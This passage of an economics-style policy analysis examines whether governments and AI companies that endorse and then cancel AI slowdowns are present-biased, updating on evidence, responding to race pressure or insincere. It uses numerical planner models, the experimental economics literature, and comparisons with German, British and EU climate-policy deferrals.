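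The companies should not be able to control the conditions in such a rule. If a government promised to pause at a threshold unless the cost had risen above 14, companies could avoid the pause by building at full speed, as they could with no rule at all. A rule that depended only on the danger would prevent this, but companies could still manipulate it if they ran the tests themselves.

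## How can present bias be told apart from new evidence and race pressure?

Suppose a government endorses a slowdown of AI for next year and cancels it when next year comes. It may be present-biased, have learned that the danger is smaller than it thought, or have found that a rival is not slowing down. The reason matters because a binding commitment would help a present-biased government but would force a better-informed one to carry out a slowdown it no longer needs.

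### Three planners who cancel the same slowdown

Three hypothetical planners each face a slowdown that costs 10 and expect a benefit of 14 from it. The present-biased planner, with a β of 0.6, values the slowdown at +2.4 in advance and −1.6 on the day, as before.

The updating planner has no present bias. It thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the danger is real, and removing a real danger is worth 20. The expected benefit is therefore 14, and the slowdown has a net value of +4. Before the start date, tests lower its estimate to 40 percent. The expected benefit falls to 8, and the net value of the slowdown falls to −2.

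The racing planner also has no present bias, but its benefit from slowing down depends on a rival. The benefit is 14 if the rival slows down too, but only 8 if the rival carries on, because the rival may then create the same danger. The planner endorses the slowdown in advance because it expects the rival to join in. On the day, the rival has not done so, and the slowdown is worth −2.

All three planners endorse the slowdown and then cancel it. Only the present-biased one has a preference reversal in the strict sense, because nothing changed for it except the date. But an outsider may not see the changes that led the others to cancel, such as a confidential test result or an intelligence report about a foreign laboratory.

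If the racing planner put the chance that its rival would slow down at q, it valued the benefit of the slowdown at 14q + 8(1 − q), which exceeds the cost of 10 when q is above one third. It could therefore have endorsed the slowdown in good faith while thinking that the rival would probably not slow down.

### Offers that would restore support

An outsider can learn more by asking what would change each planner's mind on the day.

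| Planner | In advance | On the day | If the start moves one period later | If the rival verifiably slows down | Wants to bind itself in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present-biased (β = 0.6) | +2.4 | −1.6 | +2.4 | −1.6 | Yes, if sophisticated |
| Updating (chance of danger falls to 40 percent) | +4 | −2 | −2 | −2 | No |
| Racing (rival does not slow down) | +4 | −2 | −2 | +4 | Only if the rival is bound too |

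Moving the start date one period later restores only the present-biased planner's support, because the cost and the benefit both lie in the future again. The updating planner still thinks the danger is small, and the racing planner's rival is still racing. (A racing planner that expected the rival to join in by the later date would agree to the delay too.)

This offer can mislead an outsider if the planner has a good reason to wait. In the earlier option-value example, a patient government preferred to wait for tests before deciding. It would also welcome a later date if it could still cancel. The outsider should therefore offer a choice between starting now and starting on a fixed later date whatever the tests show. If waiting brings a loss of 2, the patient government values the fixed later start at +2 and starting now at +4, so it prefers to start now. The present-biased planner values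 the later start at +1.2 and starting now at −1.6, so it prefers the later start.

Once the rival's restraint is verified, the racing planner supports the pause again, but the present-biased planner does not, because it had already assumed the full benefit of 14. AI companies' public requests resemble those of a racing planner. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of AI companies, describes each company and country as under pressure not to slow down alone. According to Fortune (2026), the laboratories want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. But a company loses nothing by asking for verification that nobody can yet provide, and the signatories say that the tools to pace the whole industry do not exist. The request would be better evidence of race pressure if the tools existed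 and the company then slowed down.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. The racing planner's position is easier, because it wants to slow down if its rival does. In a true prisoner's dilemma, proof of the rival's restraint would not be enough to make a company slow down. Suppose a company could take its rival's customers by carrying on while the rival slowed, and this raised the cost of slowing from 10 to 16. The company would then refuse to slow even with a benefit of 14. It would still sign an agreement that penalised both companies for carrying on, if it preferred a joint slowdown to none. The outsider should therefore offer a joint, enforceable agreement as well as proof of restraint.

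A planner can also be both biased and racing. With a β of 0.6 and a rival that carries on, the slowdown is worth −10 + 0.6 × 8 = −5.2. If the rival slows down too, the value rises only to −1.6, so the planner still declines, which reveals its bias. With a β of 0.8, the value rises from −3.6 to +1.2 when the rival slows down. The planner then accepts the slowdown, so it looks like a racing planner with no bias.

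The planners also differ in whether they want to bind themselves. A sophisticated present-biased planner wants a commitment even if nobody else makes one. The racing planner wants a mutual commitment, since binding itself alone could leave it with a payoff of −2. The updating planner loses by giving up its freedom to respond to evidence. Suppose it expects the tests to raise its estimate of the danger to 90 percent with a probability of 0.6, and to lower it to 40 percent otherwise. A binding slowdown has an expected payoff of +4. If the planner can still choose, it slows down only after the worrying result, when the benefit is 18 and the net gain is 8, so its expected payoff is 0.6 × 8 = +4.8.

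A planner with no interest in commitment may still be present-biased, because a naive planner expects to follow through and sees no need to bind itself.

### Endorsements that were never sincere

A planner may also endorse a slowdown that it never intends to carry out. Suppose it privately thinks the benefit is 6, so the slowdown is worth −4 at every date, but announcing the slowdown earns it goodwill worth 1. It makes the announcement and later cancels the slowdown.

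Critics have suggested that AI companies have commercial motives for calling for limits on AI. When Amodei proposed in June 2026 that the government should be able to block dangerous AI, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of using frightening scenarios as marketing or trying to lock in its dominance. TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* reports criticism that the rules Amodei wants would hold back smaller competitors. Homeland Security Newswire asked whether the September call was a safety pause or a strategic retreat, and noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were competing for market dominance before their share listings.

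These accusations have different implications for a deferred pause. A company that talks about danger only for publicity will cancel the pause when it is due to begin. A company that wants rules because they hurt its competitors has a strong reason to see them carried out, so its motive, though selfish, would not produce a reversal.

Some evidence suggests that the fear is real. TheWrap reports that a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic wrote that executives moderate their language in the press but express the same fear in private. This is one person's account, but he was criticising his former employer for racing ahead, so he had no obvious reason to flatter its leaders. Even so, executives can fear AI without intending to slow down.

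Offering a later date does not expose an insincere planner, because it can simply make another announcement. A better test is to offer to make the later slowdown binding at no extra charge. The insincere planner refuses because the slowdown itself would leave it worse off by 4. A naive present-biased planner accepts because it expects to slow down anyway. An updating planner may also refuse, but would accept an obligation that lapsed if agreed tests showed little danger.

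### How often an unbiased planner should cancel

If nobody can make such offers, an outsider can count how often a planner cancels a planned pause. A planner that weighs evidence correctly should not expect new evidence to raise or lower its estimate of the risk on average. If it expected reassurance, it should already have lowered the estimate.

The updating planner starts at 70 percent and expects tests to move it to 90 or 40 percent. The probability-weighted average of the two results must equal 70, so the higher one has a 60 percent chance (0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 40 = 70). The planner slows down after the higher result and cancels after the lower one, so if it faces the same situation at many thresholds, it should carry out about 60 percent of its planned slowdowns. The chance that it cancels three in a row is 6.4 percent (0.4³), and the chance of ten in a row is about 0.01 percent. Ten cancellations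 in a row would therefore be strong evidence of something other than honest updating.

Counting cancellations can miss present bias, though. A planner with β = 0.6 who received the same evidence would value the slowdown at −10 + 0.6 × 18 = +0.8 after the worrying result, so it would also go ahead with the slowdown 60 percent of the time. Only a planner with β below about 0.56 would cancel every time.

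A long run of cancellations can also result from new evidence, without present bias, if the danger is unlikely but enormous. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a danger whose removal would be worth 70. The expected benefit is again 14, so it endorses the slowdown. If tests then reveal whether the danger is real, it cancels 80 percent of the time. The chance of three cancellations in a row is 51 percent, and the chance of ten is 11 percent. Many people who worry about AI describe the danger in roughly these terms, as a small chance of an immense loss.

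An outsider therefore needs to know how likely the planner thought a slowdown was to go ahead. If a government puts the chance at 20 percent beforehand, cancelling four slowdowns out of five matches its forecast. If it puts the chance near 100 percent, a few cancellations show that it misjudged something, which could be its own present bias, the evidence or its rivals. To help outsiders tell which, officials would have to forecast each one separately.

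The AI record is too short for this test. No government or company in it has endorsed and cancelled a slowdown three times, and even three would not be conclusive. Singling out the actor with the most cancellations would also be misleading. If sixteen companies, the number that signed the Seoul commitments, each faced three thresholds and updated correctly, the chance that at least one would cancel all three is about 65 percent. Successive cancellations are not always independent. A government that misunderstands AI in one respect may make the same mistake at each threshold, in which case ten cancellations would be evidence of only one error.

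### What economists can infer from a changed plan

Economists have the same difficulty with people, even in experiments that they control. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separated three properties that researchers often run together:

- Stationarity means that, on any given day, a person's choice between two payoffs depends on their sizes and the gap between them, and not on how far away they both are.
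- Time invariance means that a person gives the same answer on different days to a question about payoffs the same distance away.
- Time consistency means that a person ranks two dated payoffs the same way as the dates approach.

Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. The present-biased planner satisfies time invariance, because it applies the same formula every day, but it violates stationarity and so changes its plans. The updating and racing planners violate time invariance, because their circumstances change. When a government says "not now, but later", it shows only that its preferences are not stationary. Concluding that it will also say "not now" later requires assuming time invariance. Millner and Heal relied on the same distinction when they argued that a group could plan consistently by changing its members' influence over time.

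Halevy tested the assumption on first-year students in Canada. They chose between $100 immediately and between $99 and $110 a week later, and faced the same choice for payments four and five weeks away. Four weeks later, they chose again between the payments that had been four and five weeks away. Of the 117 students in the main analysis, 22 looked present-biased in the first session, because they demanded more for a week's wait when the wait began immediately. Eight of these kept to their earlier choice when the date arrived, and only three fitted the beta-delta pattern exactly, with the same bias in both sessions. Another 25 students changed their plans although their first answers had shown no bias.

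Halevy thinks a lack of cash explains many of the changes, since some students may have needed money more urgently on one day than on another. A government could be in the same position if a slowdown came due during a recession. The results show that a person's preference for "later" is a weak guide to what she will do, but they don't show that present bias is rare, because they concern payments of money, which Chaudhry and Hussain consider a poorer measure than effort.

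In *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, Strack and Taubinsky (2021) showed that when people learn something between planning and acting, a researcher can rule out time consistency in a choice between two options, such as slowing down or not, only if the person reverses every time. In their example, a well-known experiment, about half of the participants chose a healthy snack a week ahead, but only about 20 percent did so on the day. Most economists would call this present bias, but by Strack and Taubinsky's test it does not rule out time consistency.

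Strack and Taubinsky reproduced these figures in an example in which nobody is present-biased. On the day, each person has a 20 percent chance of feeling overfull and strongly preferring the healthy snack, and an 80 percent chance of mildly preferring the unhealthy one. Someone who doesn't yet know how she will feel chooses the healthy snack in advance, because the strong preference outweighs the mild one. If 38 percent of people don't yet know and the rest do, half choose the healthy snack in advance and a fifth choose it on the day. Everyone who switches moves to the unhealthy snack. The case of the unlikely but enormous danger has the same structure, with the slowdown in place of the healthy snack.

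Their other example shows how badly an estimate of β can go wrong. A worker plans to split a task evenly between two days but on average does 45 percent of it on the first day. The same data give a β anywhere from 0.15 (extreme present bias) to 8.17 (a strong bias towards the future), depending on when the worker learns how hard each day will be, how the two days' difficulties are related and how quickly effort becomes tiring. Adding data on whether people buy commitment contracts does not solve the problem.

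In their 2026 published version, Strack and Taubinsky add that researchers can identify time inconsistency if they can price people's preferences in something stable, such as money paid in the distant future. In the running example, the updating planner would price the slowdown at +4 beforehand. On the day, its price would be +8 after the worrying result and −2 after the reassuring one, which averages +4. The present-biased planner would also start at +4, because β reduces the distant money and the slowdown equally, but on the day its price would be −1.6/0.6, or about −2.7. Researchers could therefore detect the bias from a fall in the average price, however often the planner cancelled.

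This method may not work for AI. It requires the value of distant money to stay the same between the two dates, but evidence that AI is more powerful or dangerous could change what people expect money to buy in twenty years. It also requires many observations, and there is only one historical sequence of decisions to study. *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models* (2023) finds that dynamic inconsistency is very difficult to detect when researchers see only the choices a person made along the way.

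### Other planners who look naive

Two further models produce behavior very close to naive present bias in people who have no present bias. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, describe a perfectly patient person who sees the future imprecisely. She combines a noisy impression of each future payoff with her general expectation of what such payoffs are worth. Her impressions of more distant payoffs are noisier, so she gives them less weight. If her general expectation is zero and the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay t, she acts on average as if she multiplied a payoff by 1/(1 + αt), where α measures how noisy her view is.

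With α at two thirds, a benefit one period away counts for 0.6 of its value, as it does for the present-biased planner. When the slowdown is due, this planner values it at −10 + 8.4 = −1.6. Two periods earlier, it values the cost of 10 at 4.3 and the benefit of 14 at 4.7, so it narrowly endorses the slowdown. An observer who knew the true payoffs could predict the reversal. But the planner would not give anything up to bind itself, because it expects to judge the payoffs more accurately later.

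Gabaix and Laibson compare imprecise foresight to a driver who sees a distant pothole. Most potholes are small, so she underestimates a large one and does not brake in time. A government that judges AI by the usual harms of new technology could make the same mistake without caring any less about the future. It would need better forecasts more than a binding rule. In their model, people look less biased when they have more experience, more time to think or more at stake. If careful briefings restored a government's support for a pause on the day it was due to start, imprecise foresight would be the more likely explanation. But briefings might also persuade a present-biased government by raising its estimate of the benefit, so they should aim for accuracy rather than persuasion.

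*Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (Chatterjee and Garrett, 2026) models borrowers whose patience varies at random. They learn in each period how much they value the future, and they overestimate the chance that they will be patient later. A government might similarly believe that next year will be politically calmer, and plan to slow down then if it turns out to be patient. If it is impatient every time, it always declines to slow down but never breaks its plan. No single failure surprises it, because it knew it might be impatient. A fully naive present-biased person is the limiting case, who is certain of being patient later.

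The two views lead to opposite judgments of the same deferral. On the long-run view, a planner with a β of 0.6 loses 4 by cancelling. Chatterjee and Garrett instead judge borrowers by the discounting they turn out to have, because the borrowers' preferences never conflict. By that standard, a government that values the slowdown at −1.6 on the day is right to cancel, and its mistake was to expect more patience. Choices alone cannot settle which standard is correct. But a government would have a reason to bind itself if it regretted its impatience, and not if it had merely misjudged political conditions.

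### Cases from the AI record

Meyer (2023), in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*, reported that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had hardly responded to the 2023 letter calling for an AI pause. They had not endorsed the pause, so their silence was not a preference reversal. The letter's supporters, however, may have changed their minds because of events since then. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a policy research group, points out that AI has spread widely, yet humanity has survived and American unemployment is only 4.3 percent.

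A supporter who dropped the idea of a pause for these reasons would be an updating planner, though not necessarily a careful one. Unemployment figures are weak evidence about whether people could lose control of AI, and so are a few quiet years about the risk of a rare catastrophe. The Internet Governance Project published its argument in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face incident, and a consistent updater should also have given that incident weight.

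Amodei's change of mind is harder to attribute to present bias. In 2023 he saw little point in a pause, but in September 2026 he wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months" of the need to pace AI, according to The American Conservative's *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*. Lawfare describes his approach to policy as evidence-driven. Present bias weakens support for a slowdown as its downsides become immediate, whereas his support grew. His shift fits a response to new evidence better, though it does not show what he will do if slowing down requires greater sacrifices.

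Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause looks most like race pressure. The new policy reportedly made a pause depend on having a significant lead over rivals. A present-biased company would more likely have kept the pledge and put off the pause. Proposals for a pause now often depend on rivals too. Fudan University describes one that would require laboratories in several countries to stop together, under verification, on the grounds that a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind and achieve much less.

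Anthropic already had strong competitors when it made the pledge, so competition alone does not explain why it changed course. It may have hoped that other companies would make the same promise, or its lead may have shrunk. It may also have underestimated in 2023 how much a pause would hurt, which would be closer to naive present bias. Its later decision to delay a training run without waiting for rivals doesn't refute the race explanation, because a racing planner in the example would accept a smaller slowdown that cost 5 and still brought a benefit of 8. The most informative test would be to offer Anthropic verified restraint by its rivals, which nobody has done yet.

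The EU's postponement of its high-risk duties comes closest to the present-biased pattern, although the duties would not have slowed frontier AI. Legislators did not say that the danger had fallen, and they replaced the old dates with fixed new ones, as a present-biased planner would. Race pressure may have contributed, since competitiveness was part of the discussion around the change. Legislators also had an ordinary reason to postpone, because complying without finished standards would have been more expensive in August 2026 than it should be later. That reason will no longer apply if the standards and the national authorities are ready by December 2027. Another postponement then, with no new evidence about the danger and no new pressure from abroad, would be much stronger evidence of present bias than the first.

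## What does climate policy show about costs scheduled for later governments?

Since the early 1990s, governments have promised to make costly cuts in greenhouse gas emissions at later dates, so climate policy offers a much longer record than AI policy. The timing of costs and benefits resembles that of an AI slowdown, since cutting emissions costs money soon and most of the benefit arrives decades later, usually under a different government. Courts, expert committees and the UN also track what governments promised and did, which makes it easier to see who put off a cost and why.

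### The cuts Germany left until after 2030

In December 2019 Germany passed a climate law with yearly emission limits up to 2030. According to Ecologic Institute's *The German Federal Constitutional Court's Decision on the Climate Change Act*, legislators dropped targets for later years while drafting the law and left the government to set limits for the 2030s by regulation in 2025. Several individuals and environmental groups challenged the law in court.

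Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in March 2021 that the Federal Climate Change Act violated fundamental rights because it did not specify emission cuts from 2031 onwards in enough detail (*Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful*, 2021). The judges objected that the provisions "irreversibly offload major emission reduction burdens onto periods after 2030" (Clean Energy Wire, *German top court finds key climate legislation insufficient*). They rejected the other complaints, so they did not order a stricter target for 2030. The legislature had until the end of 2022 to revise the law (Jones Day, *German Constitutional Court Climate Change Act is partially unconstitutional*).

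Present bias would lead a government to schedule larger cuts for later. Suppose a country must cut emissions by 12 units over three periods, and a cut of x in one period costs x²/2, so large cuts cost disproportionately more. The cheapest plan is to cut 4 units in each period. A planner with a β of 0.6 and a δ of 1 gives later costs only 0.6 of their weight, so it makes today's cut 0.6 times as large as each later one. A naive planner does the same in the second period, making that cut 0.6 times as large as the third.

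| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest plan | 4 | 4 | 4 | 24 |
| What the first planner intends | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 25.1 |
| What naive planners do | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5.8 | 26.5 |

The country still cuts 12 units, but the last government makes nearly half of the cuts and the total cost is 10 percent higher. Foresight helps little, because a sophisticated first government, which knows that the second will do less than its share, cuts 2.9 units instead of 2.8. A government with a low δ would also leave most of the work until later, but with present bias the second government cuts less than the first one planned.

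The German government pledged to comply quickly with the ruling, according to International IDEA's *Neubauer et al. v Germany*. Within months legislators had raised the 2030 emissions target from 55 to 65 percent below 1990 levels and moved the climate neutrality date from 2050 to 2045. By 2026 emissions were about 48 percent below 1990 levels, according to Hansen's *Germany set to miss 2030 climate goals, independent body warns* (2026). Emissions fell by only 0.1 percent in 2025, and the government's Council of Experts on Climate Change expects the country to exceed its emissions budget for the decade (*Compliance with emissions budget by 2030 not confirmed*, 2026).

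The likely excess is 60 to 100 million tonnes, or about five to eight weeks of current emissions. Since a 2024 amendment, the government has had to take corrective measures only if the council finds an excess in two successive years. SFV (2026), a solar-energy association that is a party to the dispute, argued in a court brief that this rule gives the government a legal way to avoid any correction.

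### The gap between pledges and policies

In October 2026, the UN Environment Programme projected warming of 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if countries carry out their climate pledges, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). If they also met their net-zero targets, warming would be about 2.1°C. Pledges for the next decade would therefore reduce projected warming by 0.2°C, and the net-zero targets, most of which fall around the middle of the century or later, would reduce it by another 0.5°C. Governments promise more when the date is further away, as present-biased planners would, but governments that never intended to keep their promises would do the same.

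Only six G20 members are likely to meet their unconditional 2030 targets under current policies, and the EU and the UK are not among them. All but three G20 members have submitted new targets for 2035, but only Mexico strengthened its 2030 target in its latest plan. This is weaker evidence that governments put off costs than it appears, because countries were due to submit 2035 targets in this round anyway.

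The required cuts have also become steeper, as in the three-period example. Limiting warming to 1.5°C with almost no overshoot would have taken cuts of 5.0 percent a year from 2019, according to the part of UNEP's summary reprinted by the blog Desdemona Despair in *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). UNEP now considers that goal no longer achievable. Its best remaining scenario requires cuts of 5.7 percent a year from 2025 to 2035, and warming would still peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C before falling back. Every five more years at current emissions would raise the peak by about 0.1°C. Fully meeting current pledges would cut emissions by 5 to 8 percent by 2030, but an 18 percent cut is needed, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). "We procrastinated, and now we are saying this window has closed," said UNEP's head, Inger Andersen, in National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030*.

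Much of this may not be procrastination, because a country pays for its own emissions cuts but shares the benefit with the whole world. That gives it a reason to do too little even with a β of 1. The figures also depend on which countries are counted. The gap between pledges and policies narrowed in 2026 mainly because UNEP removed the pledge of the United States, which had left the Paris Agreement.

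### Two start dates that moved

In November 2020 Boris Johnson's government said it would end sales of new petrol and diesel cars in the UK in 2030. Conservative governments had previously planned to do this in 2040 and then in 2035. In September 2023 another Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, postponed the date to 2035, citing the cost to families and other countries' later dates. Labour won the 2024 election and confirmed the 2030 date in April 2025, although some hybrids can remain on sale until 2035.

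Car makers also have yearly quotas for zero-emission cars, which began at 22 percent of sales in 2024 and rise to 80 percent in 2030. Sunak's government introduced these quotas despite delaying the ban. On the day Labour restored the ban's earlier date of 2030, it also loosened the near-term quotas by cutting the fine for missing them from £15,000 to £12,000 per car and letting makers meet more of their obligations in later years.

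The EU made a similar pair of decisions. In 2023 it adopted a second carbon market, due to start in 2027, that will charge suppliers of heating and road fuels for the carbon dioxide these fuels release. In late 2025 governments and the European Parliament agreed to delay it until 2028, in a deal that also set a target of cutting net emissions by 90 percent by 2040. The 2023 law allowed a one-year delay if energy prices were exceptionally high, but legislators changed the law instead of waiting to see whether prices met that condition. Evaluations that UNEP reviewed found that carbon taxes and trading schemes cut emissions by 5 to 13 percent, so even a one-year delay probably has some effect on emissions.

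### Which of these cases look like present bias?

The EU's delay of its carbon market fits a preference reversal best, like its postponement of the high-risk AI duties. The market was a little over a year from starting, and legislators chose a fixed later date without claiming that climate change had become less dangerous. Race pressure explains little, because all member states would have started together and people can't move their heating or commuting abroad. However, energy had become more expensive since 2022, and some governments wanted more time to protect poorer households.

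Sunak's delay fits the beta-delta model less well, because the ban was still seven years away and both its costs and its benefits lay in the future. β applies equally to both and cancels out, so a planner who had preferred the 2030 date should still have preferred it. The immediate cost may have been political, since an election was due within about sixteen months and some drivers disliked the ban. That would bring the case closer to Bisin and colleagues' model, in which candidates must cater to present-biased voters.

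Turnover between parties explains only some of the British changes. Labour's victory accounts for the return to 2030, but the earlier changes all happened under the Conservatives. Harstad and Kessler's model of turnover does not explain Sunak's delay in 2023. His party was far behind in the polls, so it could expect its rivals to bear the cost of a 2030 ban, which gave it less reason to delay. A simpler explanation is that leaders disagreed about whether the ban was worth its cost, which does not require any of them to be present-biased.

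Labour's 2025 decision looks more like present bias, because the same government eased the requirements for the next few years while endorsing a ban that would begin after the next election. But the government presented the changes as help for car makers facing new American tariffs, which were a real change in circumstances.

Germany is the only one of these cases in which independent advisers checked the government's forecast. Official projections showed the country staying within its emissions budget, but the Council of Experts on Climate Change (2026) disagreed. The Council also thought the government had probably greatly overestimated the emissions cuts from its March 2026 climate programme, and complained that ministers had made extensive changes on 18 March, too late for a proper review. A naive planner would also be too optimistic about its own future cuts. However, an excess of five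 to eight weeks' emissions over ten years could be an honest forecasting error, and a government has political reasons to publish a favourable forecast.

### The carbon budgets that Britain met

The UK has a better record on its overall emissions limits than on cars. Under the Climate Change Act 2008, the government sets a legal limit on emissions, called a carbon budget, for each five-year period. It does so about twelve years before the period begins, which is early enough that present bias should not distort the limit. The independent Climate Change Committee recommends the level and reports to Parliament every year on progress, and the government has to reply.

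The UK met the first three budgets.

| Period | Limit (million tonnes) | Emissions below the limit | Outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–12 | 3,018 | 1 percent | Recession |
| 2013–17 | 2,782 | 14 percent | Lasting effects of the recession, accounting changes |
| 2018–22 | 2,544 | 15 percent | The pandemic, lasting effects of the recession |

The Climate Change Committee attributed much of the surplus to these outside events, and it advised the government not to use the third budget's surplus to loosen the next one. Meeting all three budgets is therefore weaker evidence of commitment than it seems. If a recession lowers the cost of a promised measure from 10 to 8, a planner with a β of 0.6 carries it out, because its value is now −8 + 0.6 × 14 = +0.4, but the planner is as biased as before.

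Policy also contributed, most clearly in ending coal power. In 2015 the government announced that coal plants would close by 2025. It later brought the deadline forward to October 2024, and the last plant closed on 30 September 2024. The deadline was easy to meet because little coal power was left by then. A tax on power stations' carbon emissions, in place since 2013, had helped to cut coal's share of electricity from about 40 percent in 2012 to about 2 percent in 2020.

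### Paying now so that a successor will act

*Investment Policy for Time-Inconsistent Discounters* (Harstad, 2015) models a planner that cannot bind its successors but can influence what they choose. In the model, if the planner invests in technology that makes cutting emissions cheaper, a later government will choose to cut more.

Such an investment is worth more to a planner that doubts its successor. In the running example, if research done now lowered the later cost of a slowdown from 10 to 8, the successor would go ahead with the slowdown instead of declining.

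- A sophisticated planner with a β of 0.6 values the research at 0.6 × (14 − 8) = 3.6, because it secures a slowdown that would not otherwise happen.
- A naive planner with the same β values it at 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, because it expects the slowdown anyway and counts only the saving.
- A planner with no present bias values it at 2, because its successor really would slow down anyway.

Harstad measures the strategic motive by the subsidy that a sophisticated planner would need to offer a naive investor. In this example, the research is worth three times as much to the sophisticated planner as to the naive one, so the subsidy would be 200 percent of its value to the naive investor. With a β of 1, the subsidy would be zero, as Harstad finds in general for exponential discounting. But the cost of the research is immediate, so even the sophisticated planner will spend at most 3.6 on it.

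The same reasoning favours taxing "brown" technology, such as drilling equipment, because it makes pollution more attractive to later governments. Long contracts for computing power might be the AI equivalent if they raise the cost of a future pause, and cheap ways to verify that a laboratory has stopped training might be a counterpart to clean energy.

Harstad (2020), in *Technology and Time Inconsistency*, found that time inconsistency can justify subsidies about as large as those justified by market failures such as pollution. Together, the two reasons justify more than the sum of the separate subsidies. Fear of losing power is enough to produce the effect. The 2015 paper also recommends larger subsidies for basic research than for later stages of production, because basic research influences more of the decisions that follow. That result does not hold for beta-delta discounting, so it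 gives no reason to favour basic safety research if a government's bias takes the form used here.

Other economists have studied how present bias affects the best carbon tax. Larry Karp did early work on global warming with discount rates that change over time. Reyer Gerlagh and Matti Liski later studied commitment in climate policy, as did Terrence Iverson and Karp. Li, Wong and Zhao (2026), in *Mitigating Climate Risk in a Present-Biased World*, say that these models usually needed simplifying assumptions to be solved. Their own model adds uncertainty and capital adjustment costs. In it, atmospheric carbon makes factories and buildings wear out faster, and firms don't voluntarily reduce emissions because each gains so little from its own effort.

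Li and colleagues found that the best carbon tax hardly changes with the degree of present bias (β), but small changes in the long-run discount rate (set by δ) alter it drastically. Together with an investment subsidy, the tax raises welfare by the equivalent of about 1.2 percent more capital near the economy's long-run state, and the gain depends heavily on the bias. A commitment device helps if households are willing to move spending between periods, but it hurts if they strongly prefer steady spending, because it limits how they can respond to climate shocks.

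This result seems to conflict with Harstad's large subsidies because the two models address different problems. Harstad's subsidy corrects for investors ignoring their influence on later decisions, while the households in Li and colleagues' model foresee their own bias. The planner in that model also never announces a start date that it could abandon. The result therefore suggests that economists can work out roughly how strict a policy should be without knowing β, but it is little help in predicting whether a government will introduce the policy on time.

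### How AI differs

Climate targets have deadlines and are measured in tonnes of emissions, so Germany's advisers can say by how much the country will exceed its limit. A pause tied to AI capability has no fixed date, and there is no unit like the tonne for measuring how dangerous a model is, so a government could defer the pause without leaving a comparable record of the shortfall.

The costs of climate action and of an AI pause may also move in opposite directions. Since the Paris Agreement in 2015, solar capacity has grown seven times faster than UNEP's scenarios projected, and clean energy has become much cheaper. The cost of an AI pause probably rises instead. In the earlier threshold example, acting now costs 10 and waiting one period brings a loss of 2.

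| Cost expected next time | Planner with no present bias | Naive planner with β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (falling, like clean energy) | Waits, since 7 + 2 = 9 | Waits, since 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 |
| 12 (rising, like an AI pause) | Acts now, since 12 + 2 = 14 | Waits, since 0.6 × 14 = 8.4 |

When the cost of acting is falling, planners with and without present bias both wait, so waiting is not evidence of bias. Some delay in climate policy may therefore have been sensible, although clean energy became cheap partly because some governments subsidised it while it was still expensive. Only the biased planner waits when the cost is rising. If the cost of an AI pause is rising, deferring it would be stronger evidence of present bias than the same delay in climate policy, provided that the government was not waiting for better information or for a rival to join in.

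## When is a binding commitment worth its cost if the danger is uncertain?

A binding rule makes a present-biased government carry out a slowdown it would otherwise put off, but it also makes the government slow AI when the danger turns out to be small and deferring would have been right. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) studied this trade-off for savers in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, and much of their reasoning applies to a government that may or may not need to slow AI.

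### A minimum that leaves some choice

In their model, a person divides her wealth between spending now and saving for later. She can rule out some of her choices in advance, before she learns how badly she needs money now. Nobody else can observe that need, and her present bias will make her want to spend more than it justifies. She should rule out everything except the best plan if she expects to learn nothing new, and rule out nothing if she has no present bias.

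Amador and colleagues conclude that when a person is both present-biased and unsure of her future needs, the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving. A biased person spends like an unbiased person with a greater need. With a β of 0.6, for example, someone with a need of 0.9 chooses as an unbiased person with a need of 1.5 would. If needs never exceed 1.5, anyone with a need above 0.9 wants to spend more than any unbiased person would. Ruling out that spending does no harm, because no possible need justifies it. The best minimum also restricts some people with smaller needs.

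The minimum should be higher when the bias is stronger. Suppose needs are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, and satisfaction rises with the logarithm of both spending and saving. With a β of 0.6, the model's best minimum is about 48 percent of wealth, which restricts six people in seven. With a β of 0.9, it is about 42 percent and restricts roughly one in four.

The minimum on its own is the best arrangement if and only if, roughly, greater needs do not become rarer too quickly. With a β of 0.6, a need that is 1 percent greater can be at most 3.5 percent less likely, and with a β of 0.9 the limit is 11 percent. This condition has to hold only among people whom the minimum does not restrict, and for a mild bias almost any spread of needs satisfies it. If it fails, for instance because needs cluster around a few levels, a more complicated arrangement does better, which might remove or penalize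 some intermediate choices.

The result holds whatever the source of the disagreement. Amador and colleagues apply it to citizens who write a constitution for a government that overvalues public spending, and find that under the same condition a simple spending cap is enough. The AI equivalent might be a minimum share of computing power for safety research, which a government could exceed if it learned that the danger was great. If a slowdown either happens or doesn't, the only possible minimum is the slowdown itself, so the choice is between requiring it and leaving it to the government's discretion.

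### When a rule beats discretion

Suppose the planner learns the benefit b of slowing down just before it decides. On the long-run view, it should slow AI whenever b is at least the cost c, but a present-biased planner that is free to choose at the time does so only when b is at least c/β. With c at 10 and β at 0.6, as before, it wrongly defers whenever the benefit is between 10 and about 16.7.

A rule that always requires the slowdown gains b − c in each of those cases. It loses c − b whenever the benefit is below c, and it changes nothing when the benefit is above c/β, because the planner would have acted anyway. The rule also has a cost k, which covers passing and enforcing it. It is better than discretion when

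sum of P(b) × (b − c) for b between c and c/β > sum of P(b) × (c − b) for b below c, plus k

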